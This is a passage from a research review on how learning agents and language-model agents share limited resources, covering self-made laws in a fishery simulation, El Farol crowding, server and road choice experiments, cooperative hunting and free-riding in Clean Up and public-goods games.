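The boss's behavior is puzzling because it can take no more than anyone else. Moving last lets it see how much can safely be taken from the pool, which should make it easier to conserve. Seeing what is left may make the model more likely to take it.

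### Self-made rules at three levels of supply

Real communities often save a shared resource by making rules, as Ostrom argued. Rehm let language-model agents make their own rules in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery. After each harvest, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, fine violators, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. The system tests each proposal, the agents vote, and any law with a majority runs automatically from then on.

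Expulsion changes the resource rule itself, because a group that can expel members has made the lake excludable.

Each of the five agents needs 7 units per round, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and it starves if they run out. Rehm compared three levels of supply. In the abundant version, the lake can always hold 100 units. In the other two, its capacity shrinks by up to 15 per round until it reaches 65 or 56. A group that takes half the capacity each round could harvest the following amounts over twelve rounds:

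| Supply | Final capacity | Harvest over 12 rounds | Needed by five agents | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 600 | 420 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| No slack | 65 | 420 | 420 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Too little | 56 | about 380 | 420 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

A run succeeds if it lasts twelve rounds and no agent starves. Expelled agents do not count as starved, so a run can succeed with fewer than five agents left.

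With abundant supply, laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0%. The evidence is only suggestive, because the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The gain also depended heavily on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to succeeding in four of its five runs. Four other models gained one or two successes, two did not change, and Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

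With no slack, all five agents could have survived, but only by saving the early surplus for the later rounds, when the lake yields 32.5 units and the agents need 35. Laws did not improve the success rate here, although runs lasted slightly longer with them (8.6 rounds instead of 7.4). No agent had to die, so the near-total failure suggests that the agents planned badly.

When there was too little for everyone, the lake could eventually support exactly four agents at 7 units each. Agents could see this and often proposed expelling members, but they rarely agreed to it. Of the 118 proposals whose preview named the agents to be expelled, two passed. Most would have expelled several agents at once, often including the agent that proposed it, and the agents who would have stayed voted yes 18% of the time.

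The only successful run used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its agents passed a law that expelled four of the five. The law's author was among the four expelled, and three of those four voted for it. By Rehm's measure, this run did better than one in which four agents lived and one starved, which is a reason not to treat the success rate as a measure of welfare.

Rehm then tried three changes to the version with too little fish:

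| Change | Runs without starvation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | Majority vote, almost no expulsions |
| One agent decides alone | 6 of 40 | Every proposed expulsion took effect |
| Models reason at length first | 11 of 40 | All successes involved fewer members |
| Treasury starts with 100 units | 11 of 40 | Ten successes kept all five agents |

Removing the vote helped less than it would have if voting were the only problem. But the lone decision-makers may have tried too little, since they passed only 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 for the models that reasoned at length. Reasoning helped here, whereas Rehm points out that other studies have found that reasoning models cooperate less, including by free-riding in public-goods games.

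The treasury increased the supply by 100 units, more than enough to cover a shortage of about 40, so no agent had to leave if they agreed to share the extra units. Even so, only three models succeeded with it. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each.

### What prompted agents show about learned behaviour

Language models respond to wording as well as to incentives, so the behavior of these groups may not show what resource rules do to learning agents.

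The fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios use the same numbers, so a reinforcement learner that saw only the stock and its rewards would face the same problem in all three. But Yuan and colleagues' simplest agents lasted four times as long in the fishery scenario as in the pollution scenario.

The two kinds of agent also get different chances to learn. Perolat and colleagues' learners in the commons game kept exhausting their apples for hundreds of episodes before their behaviour changed. GovSim agents remember earlier rounds, but a collapse ends the run, and the next group starts with no memory of it. Their failures therefore resemble a learner's first encounter with a stock more than its behaviour after training, although GovSim agents start with habits from human text.

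Rehm's voting experiments show how much a proposal's wording can affect votes. In one, agents voted on versions of a single law taken from an earlier run. Support was 8.3% when the preview named an agent who would be expelled at once, and 54.7% when it named nobody and the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

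In another experiment, agents voted on whether to accept their own expulsion. Acceptance rose from 4% when fish were abundant to 8% when there were just enough and 34% when there were too few for everyone. The wording differed only in its description of the lake, so these votes are better evidence about scarcity than a comparison between studies. But when there were too few fish, adding a short note about duty to the community raised acceptance from 34% to 91%, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5%.

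## Resources that are not used up but have limited room

A charging station with two sockets can serve two cars at a time. A third car gets nothing, even though charging doesn't use up the sockets. This is crowding, which happens when more agents try to use a resource at once than it has room for.

Crowding differs from depletion in what carries over to the next period. Fish left in a lake are still there next month and may have multiplied, but an hour when a charging socket stands empty is lost. A queue today also doesn't reduce the number of sockets tomorrow. Agents that share limited room therefore need to fill it without overfilling it, rather than hold back as they would with a shared stock.

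The best outcome therefore often requires agents to act differently from one another. Suppose two agents can each try for a single place worth 4. Trying subtracts 1 from an agent's reward. If both try, they block each other and each ends up with −1. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one tries, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, which is the best total. This isn't a social dilemma by the definition used earlier, because the pair does better when only one tries than when both hold back. The agents' interests still conflict, since each would rather be the one that gets the place.

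### The El Farol bar problem

The best-known model of crowding is based on a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. People can't consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

When 100 people are each deciding whether to go to a bar, a forecast of how busy it will be can't be right if they all share it. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed, but if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

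Arthur simulated the problem by giving each agent a few randomly chosen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent followed whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far, and went if that rule predicted fewer than 60. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60, but the agents kept switching rules and attendance continued to fluctuate.

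Attendance can average 60 even when the bar's space is used very inefficiently. With 40 visitors one week and 80 the next, for example, the bar has unused room in the first week and is too crowded in the second. The average also depends on the agents having different rules. Arthur points out that if every rule always predicted fewer than 60 visitors, all 100 agents would go every week.

Agents that all follow the same rule can also act differently if they choose at random whether to go to the bar or stay home. Zambrano (2004) calculated the game's Nash equilibria in mixed strategies, where agents choose at random with fixed probabilities, and found that attendance in Arthur's simulation resembles attendance in these equilibria.

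### Robots that hid their food

An agent that has found a place with limited room has a reason to stop others from finding it. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this in groups of 10 simulated robots. Each group had a food source that never ran out, but only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

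A robot gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost a point for each unit near a poison source, which looked like the food from a distance. The population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups. After each generation, the best 200 robots supplied the genomes for the next. The researchers ran this for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

The robots could also emit blue light without penalty. At first they did so at random. As they evolved to find the food and stay there, more light came from that spot because more robots were there. Robots then evolved to move towards the light, which revealed the food's location even though no robot had evolved to signal it.

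To measure how much the robots' light revealed about the food's location, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by brightness. Their index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in a quarter of any rank, and 1 if the ranking always reveals where it is. The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46 as the robots evolved to emit less light near food. It stayed significantly higher in a comparison experiment where the robots had to keep emitting light at random.

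By the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% emitted it for more than half their time there. On average, robots were still slightly attracted to blue light.

The robots did not completely stop lighting up near food, because staying dark became less useful as more robots did it. When light is a good guide to food, other robots follow it, so a robot that lights up near food soon faces more competition. Once most robots stay dark near food, light is a poor guide and attracts fewer followers, so a robot loses little by lighting up. Mutation keeps producing robots that light up near food, and selection against them is weak.

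Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by cutting the rates of mutation and genetic mixing to a hundredth of their previous values from generation 250 onwards. Robots near food then emitted light 8% of the time instead of 12%. The light still revealed as much about the food's location, because the robots had also become better foragers and more of them were at the food.

The experiment had no version with room for all ten robots, so it can't show how much of the concealment was due to crowding. Selection favoured robots that did better than others, so helping a rival find food could have been a slight disadvantage even with unlimited room. If selection acted on whole groups instead, revealing the food would be more advantageous.

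### How many places for how many agents

When agents can't hide a resource or talk to one another, each has to decide whether to try for a place. One simple method is for each agent to try with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N is the number of agents. On average, C agents try, but the number varies from round to round.

With seven agents and two places, each tries with probability 2/7. The probability that exactly k agents try is

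P(k) = (number of ways to choose k of 7) × (2/7)ᵏ × (5/7)⁷⁻ᵏ

No agent tries to use the resource in about 9% of rounds and only one tries in about 27%, so at least one place stays empty in 36% of rounds. Exactly two agents try in about 32% of rounds. In the remaining 32%, more than two try and overload the resource.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used this method as a baseline for seven agents run by small language models such as GPT-2, the largest with only 410 million parameters. The resource had between one and six places. Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program then calculated q, the probability the model gave to there being enough room, and made the agent try with probability

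d × q + (1 − d) × (1 − q)

Here d is the agent's disposition, a number from 0 to 1. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. In the more elaborate versions, dispositions started evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and changed with experience. In the most elaborate version, agents also joined groups with similar dispositions.

With fewer than four places, the two most elaborate versions overloaded the resource more often than the baseline did. With four or more, they overloaded it less often, and almost never when places were plentiful. The change came when there were about half as many places as agents, and Johnson found the same threshold with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that the ratio of places to agents determines whether more sophisticated agents help or do harm.

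However, agents that simply toss a fair coin, without looking at the capacity or at past rounds, have the same crossover. The table shows how often seven independent agents would overload the resource:

| Places | Each tries with probability places/7 | Each tries with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

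The crossover is weak evidence about sophistication because Johnson's design pushes the elaborate versions towards this pattern. If dispositions are evenly spaced and the models make the same forecast, the formula makes the agents try to use the resource half the time on average, whatever the forecast. With one place, the agents that formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the coin-tossers' 94%.

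Overload was low when there were many places, but some room also went unused. Johnson reports that only about three or four agents in the grouped version tried for a place even when there was room for more. With six places, two or three would stay empty.

The baseline also has an unfair advantage, because Johnson gives it the right probability but does not give the language models the number of places or agents. He advises that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should use identical cheap software. That software would need both numbers, and a more capable agent could use them too.

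Grouping was also programmed in, and Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups on their own. With 15 agents, grouping cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

Johnson explains this by the size of the blocks of agents that act together. If each block moves as one, independently of the others, the variation in demand grows with the sum of the squares of the block sizes. That sum is 7² = 49 for seven agents in one block, but 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for blocks of three, three and one. Smaller blocks make extreme crowds less likely, but agents that keep dividing this way also fail to fill a larger resource.

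Johnson also reports that some agents scored well even though the resource was usually overloaded. When there was only one place, agents in the grouped version that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. But an agent also won by staying away when others overloaded the resource. The resource had enough room in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine in ten of these wins came from staying away, and the agents rarely got the place.

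### Larger models that knew the capacity

In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) told more capable models how many agents and places there were. With four agents and two places, smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds. Larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5%. Agents that each independently tried for a place with probability 2/4 would overload it in 31.25%.

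Mori and Johnson suggest that the models reason alike and so make correlated choices. If N agents each try with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number that try is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If four agents each choose a resource with probability 1/2, the variance of the number choosing it is 1 when they choose independently and 4 when they always choose alike. Correlated choices can therefore make extreme crowds more common even if average demand matches the capacity.

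Correlated choices can't fully explain the larger models' result, though. An overload needs at least three agents trying to use the resource, so overloading 72.5% of rounds requires an average of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, agents trying per round. The larger models must therefore have tried too often on average.

The scoring gave them a reason to do so. As in Johnson's study, agents won by trying when there was room or by holding back when there wasn't. With four agents and two places, an agent that tries wins if at most one other agent tries, while an agent that holds back wins only if all the others try. If the agents choose independently, the two choices are equally likely to win when each agent tries with probability 0.65, and they then overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to what self-interested players would produce.

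The larger models overloaded the resource more often than this, but the cause is unclear. Mori and Johnson caution that differences between runs in the agents' prompted personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added may have affected the comparison. Personality made a large difference in groups of three agents with one place. Agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and agents told to be cautious did so in 25%, about the same as the 26% expected if each agent tried with probability 1/3.

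### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides better evidence that agents can leave room unused when they make similar choices. Each agent had one computing job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two servers. Server A had failed and recovered. The official status report still listed it as unavailable, but all the agents saw a record of a job that had succeeded there.

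In the main test, nine jobs remained and there was time for one more round. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine choose A, they complete six jobs and B goes unused. If seven choose A and two choose B, they complete eight jobs, the maximum.

Even a selfish agent has no reason to be one of nine at A, because it would have a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job there and would be certain to finish it at B. If nine agents choose independently, each with the same probability of choosing A, they can finish at most 7.40 jobs on average. They reach that average when each chooses A about 74% of the time.

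None of the five models tested reached this level. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed between 6.00 and 6.04 on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending about two thirds of its jobs to the smaller server, and completed 4.88.

The nine agents in a group ran on the same model, received identical prompts and couldn't see one another's choices. They also hadn't been told how many jobs remained, but telling Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna that nine agents were still active didn't reduce the crowding. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna chose it no less often on average.

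Giving the agents different information worked better. The researchers added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another, each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of completed jobs across 24 groups:

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
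|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving each agent a different number helped Sol and Gemini because these models' choices depended on the number they saw. In a separate test, Sol chose A whenever its number was below 0.7 and chose B for about two thirds of the higher numbers. When everyone in a group saw the same high number, most of them therefore crowded into B, the smaller server.

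The numbers barely changed how often agents chose each server overall. Sol sent 160 of 216 jobs to A when groups shared a number and 158 when they didn't. The gain came from agents in the same group choosing different servers.

A common signal can still help agents coordinate if they respond to it differently, as Danassis and colleagues' simulated fishers did when they learned to take turns. Identical language models given identical prompts would differ in their responses only by chance.

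An explicit rule also helped some models. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They didn't always complete eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied from group to group. Completing eight every time would require fixing how many agents go to each server, for example by having a coordinator assign the jobs.

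The agents in this experiment could not attack one another or hide a server. Most groups lost jobs because their members made the same choice, so agents can waste a shared resource without hostility.

Making the same choice is harmless if there is enough room or time. Suppose n jobs remain, there are h rounds left, and the servers have room for a and b jobs per round. If every agent chooses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

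min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

With nine jobs and one round, the formula gives 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with nine jobs and two rounds, it gives 0. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time in all these cases, and its losses matched the formula exactly.

### Information that makes crowding worse

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a version of the El Farol problem with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The group tended to do worse when agents could see more of one another's past choices. Agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen others do, and Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing more made them react in step, so that too many or too few went at once. The researchers tested only this model, so other models might respond differently.

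A forecast of what others will do can also backfire. In an earlier experiment, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N minutes

Here crowding doesn't shut anyone out but slows everyone on the busier road. An even split gives an average of 60 minutes.

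When agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini learned each day which road had been less crowded, their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers might switch to that road. About 96% of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, and the road was still crowded after 100 rounds.

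The size of the effect depended on the model. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 Mini reason before choosing reduced its average with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, with its default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning, so more reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding.

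Copies of one model can behave differently after different experiences. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. Each agent had its own memory and could message nearby agents. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and attendance settled slightly above that number.

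Some agents stayed outside, and in one run an agent left the crowded bar and said it was making space for others. Takata and colleagues call this altruism, but the agents had no assigned goal and received no reward for being in the bar, so it is hard to say what the agent gave up.

People in the road experiment differed enough from one another to avoid the problem. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they got the tip and warning or only the previous day's travel times. Some consistently took the road that had been less crowded, while others consistently avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced out.

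Ezaki and colleagues also put people and GPT-5.4 Mini agents on the same roads and gave everyone the warning. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents kept crowding onto one road, and the people increasingly took the other. Trips averaged 71 minutes for the whole group, compared with 96 minutes in groups of only agents. But the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so anyone who sent an agent to drive for them would have had a much slower trip.

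## Rewards that several agents receive at once

Researchers use the word "shared" for at least three different reward rules. In the first, several agents split a fixed prize, which keeps them rivals. In the second, each agent present receives the full prize, so each has a reason to join in. In the third, one agent gives up something to produce a benefit for everyone, so each agent has a reason to leave the work to others.

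### Split, full and produced rewards

Suppose agents hunt prey, and only those close to a captured prey receive a reward. The table shows what each of them gets under three rules:

| Rule | One agent present | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split a prize of 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Each gets 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Each gets 2 for every agent present, but a capture needs at least two | 0 | 4 | 6 |

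When agents split the prize, each new arrival reduces the others' shares, just as if it had eaten part of an apple. If each agent gets 12 instead, a newcomer gains without reducing anyone else's reward. Under the last rule, the agents already there benefit when others join.

*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the first rule. Its predators split the capture reward equally if they reach the prey's square together. Splitting the reward creates no conflict between them because they share the objective of capturing all the prey quickly. The split would matter if each predator cared only about its own share.

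A selfish agent may accept a share of a reward if it needs help to earn it. Suppose two agents hunting together catch their prey 90% of the time. Splitting a reward of 12 equally gives each an average of 5.4. An agent that succeeds alone 30% of the time averages only 3.6, so it should hunt with a partner. If it succeeds alone 60% of the time, it averages 7.2 and should hunt by itself. If each hunter received the full 12, hunting together would be better in both cases.

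The last rule in the table comes from a hunting game in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022). In Coop Mining, one of the environments that Guo and colleagues provide, an agent can mine iron ore alone for a reward of 1. Gold ore requires a group but gives each miner a larger reward.

Some rules also reward agents that are nowhere near the capture. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), all three predators receive the same reward when any one of them touches the prey. A predator could therefore stay idle and let the others hunt, but this would also reduce its own reward, because the prey is faster than the predators and very hard for one of them to catch alone.

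An agent that benefits from a capture without helping is much like one that leaves others to contribute to a public good. As in the earlier example of contributions, an agent that does the work benefits the group but is worse off itself.

### Hunting together in Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, which Leibo and colleagues introduced alongside Gathering, two wolves learn to chase prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers.

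Increasing either the capture radius or the bonus for a joint capture raised the average number of wolves present at each capture. The effect of the bonus is better evidence of cooperation, because a larger radius would count more wolves as present even if they moved as before.

The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. Sometimes they found each other first, then hunted together. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

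Leibo and colleagues estimated payoffs by matching wolves trained with a large radius and bonus against wolves trained with small ones. The resulting matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

The rules can create both fear and greed. Suppose a wolf needs 20 steps to catch prey alone, for a reward of 1, and 30 steps if it waits for a partner. Waiting is worthwhile if the partner comes and the joint reward is above 1.5. The fear, as in a Stag Hunt, is that the partner never comes and the wolf has wasted its time. Greed may also tempt a wolf to hunt at full speed and leave its partner to work at staying close, since it would then get the joint reward without waiting.

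Wolves with higher discount factors hunted alone more often. This is surprising, because a patient wolf should be more willing to wait for a larger reward. Patient agents also cooperated less in Gathering, because the benefit of attacking comes later. That explanation doesn't apply to Wolfpack.

### Why network size had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues also trained agents with neural networks of two sizes. Agents with the larger network attacked more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack.

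The proposed explanation is that a larger network helps an agent learn the more difficult skill. In Gathering, attacking is harder than collecting apples peacefully, because an attacker has to aim at a moving rival that a peaceful agent can almost ignore. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone, because a wolf has to take account of its partner's position.

| Game | Easier behaviour to learn | Harder behaviour to learn | Effect of a larger network |
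|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collecting apples peacefully | Hitting a rival with the beam | More attacks |
| Wolfpack | Hunting alone | Coordinating a joint hunt | More joint captures |

The result is a good reason to doubt that more capable agents are always more cooperative or always more aggressive, but it is much weaker evidence about how capable agents in general will behave. The default networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the researchers compared just two sizes and didn't measure the difficulty of each skill separately. If their explanation is right, network size should stop mattering once networks are large enough to learn both skills, and the payoffs should then have more influence. Today's language models are far larger than a network needs to be to learn to aim a beam.

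In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea by changing the task's difficulty instead of the network. Two independent learners moved around a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. If they reached the stag together, each received 25. An agent that reached the stag alone lost 1, and one that reached a plant received 2.

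The researchers created eight versions by fixing or randomising the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement. When its movement wasn't random, the stag moved towards the nearest agent. In five versions, the agents learned strategies that included hunting together. In the other three, they almost always settled for plants, earning a combined reward of about 4 instead of the 50 they could have earned from the stag.

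The payoffs alone would not lead a cautious agent to choose the plants. If its partner joins the hunt with probability p, hunting yields 25p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 2 when p is above about 12%. The difficulty of meeting at a moving stag is a more likely reason for choosing the plants.

Yasir and colleagues measure complexity by how much of the environment is random, and conclude that it pushes agents towards the worse outcome. But the type of randomness seems to matter more than the amount. The agents failed when only the stag's movement was random, yet succeeded when both starting positions were random and the stag came to them. All three failures involved a stag that moved at random, although the agents learned to hunt such a stag in one other version.

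### Paying the catcher or the whole group

*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) compared two reward rules. One rewarded only the predator that caught the prey, and the other rewarded all the predators. There were up to three predators, and each learned independently.

A single predator caught the prey in about 99% of episodes when predators were at least as fast as the prey, so help was of little use. When predators had only 80% of the prey's acceleration, a single predator rarely succeeded, and larger groups did much better.

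Both predators in a pair chased the prey when only the predator that caught it received a reward, but when both received one, one predator often chased while the other blocked the prey's escape. The correlation between the areas where the chaser and the prey spent their time was 0.65, compared with 0.01 for the blocker and the prey.

If two predators hunted independently and each succeeded with probability p, the pair would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Pairs with a shared reward did much better than this, so the blockers that stayed in one area must have been helping rather than free-riding. Pairs without a shared reward did not clearly beat this prediction, but groups of three did, with or without a shared reward.

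The predators had no special mechanism for reasoning about others' thoughts. Simple learners can therefore develop different roles if helping a partner leads to a reward and hunting alone usually fails.

### Clean Up: someone has to leave the apples

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied a benefit that agents have to produce. In Clean Up, five agents collect apples worth 1 each. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river away from the apple field. Every episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to clean the river before anyone can collect any.

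An agent receives no reward for cleaning the river, and while it cleans, the others can eat the apples its work made possible. If enough other agents clean, an agent does better by staying in the field.

The researchers confirmed this by training groups in which some agents could not clean and the rest received a small extra reward based on the group's results. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same incentives in groups of people. Everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody contributes, but a person whose partners all contribute gains by not contributing.

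Ordinary reinforcement learners did poorly in Clean Up, partly because of free-riding and partly because the benefits of cleaning are hard to learn. An agent gets no immediate reward for removing waste, and the extra apples appear later in another part of the map.

### Guilt and envy as remedies

Hughes and colleagues tried to solve both problems by giving agents an aversion to inequality. In its simplest form, agent i receives

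Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. The researchers compare these penalties to envy and guilt.

If four agents eat 10 apples each while the fifth cleans and eats none, envy would reduce the cleaner's reward by 50, while guilt would reduce each of the other agents' rewards by only 0.125. This uses α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave the best results.

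A guilt penalty this small can still change behaviour, because agents in the actual game compare running totals of recent rewards. If these totals retain 95% of their value at each step, eating one apple while the others eat nothing produces a total penalty of 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which cancels the reward for the apple.

In Clean Up, when all five agents in a group had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. Delaying the penalty removed this improvement. This suggests that the penalty helps by giving agents immediate feedback about behaviour that would otherwise harm them only later.

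Envy did not help in Clean Up because punishing an agent for eating does little to teach it to clean. In a version of the commons game, a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by using a beam that took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. However, the group lost a lot of reward to these fines.

Guilt is also easy to exploit. An agent without it can stay in the field while the agents that have it do the cleaning, so most of the group must have it for it to work. Each agent must also be able to see how much the others earn, and the designer has to choose the size of the penalties. Because guilt solves the dilemma by changing the agents' rewards, it offers little protection against agents that a different designer has trained.

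### Clusters around a public good

Agents that want to be near a public good can make each other worse off even if nobody stops producing it. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes 448 agents that produce a good that spreads around a ring of 64 patches, and another 192 that consume it without producing any. Although it is called a public good, it is partly rival, because consumption reduces the amount left.

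The agents could learn only where to move. Zhang and Zhao fixed in advance which agents produced the good, so a cluster of producers is not evidence that agents learned to contribute.

Producers learned to move towards patches with more of the good, and the good they produced there attracted others. The table compares the results with those of agents that moved at random. Clustering is close to 1 when producers are spread randomly and rises as they gather in fewer patches.

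| Agents that learned | Clustering of producers | Benefit from the good | Crowding cost | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Producers only | 24.7 | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| All | 7.9 | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |

The group produces the same amount wherever its members are, so gathering adds little benefit but crowds the best patches. An agent that joins a patch with ten others receives a crowding penalty of 0.55 and raises the penalty for each of the others by 0.05. The others lose 0.5 in total, and the newcomer's reward does not include that loss.

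Zhang and Zhao then charged agents during training for the crowding they caused others. When all the agents learned, this toll raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same level as with random movement. When only producers learned, it raised welfare from 1,759 to 2,038. These totals exclude the toll, so the gains came from changes in movement.

### Language models that leave the cleaning to others

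Language models can work out that cleaning is useful and still leave it to others. *OpenSocialJax* tests them in a version of Clean Up where agents must discover which combinations of tools remove each type of waste. Five agents play five trials on the same map. They can't talk to one another, but each keeps notes between trials.

Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, as its agents learned how the tools worked. But as the trials went on, teams of five copies of the same model usually left most of the cleaning to fewer agents. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

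A team may do better if some agents specialise, so having fewer cleaners is not necessarily a sign of free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept their total cleaning and rewards high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks much more like free-riding.

The researchers also put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it did in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

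In a version of the commons game, Claude could not protect the apples in the same way. It stopped leaving apples to regrow after seeing the other agents take them. One willing agent can produce enough of a public good for a whole group, but its restraint can't preserve a shared stock if four others take everything. Each model played only three maps per game, so the exact differences between models are uncertain.

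### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a simpler public-goods game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. When all seven shared a pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributed.

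Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members could pay 1 token to add 1 token to another member's total or remove 3 from it. Members of the other group had neither option. Enforcement is itself a social dilemma, as with the community rules that Ostrom studied.

The game lasted 15 rounds. The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding:

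| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
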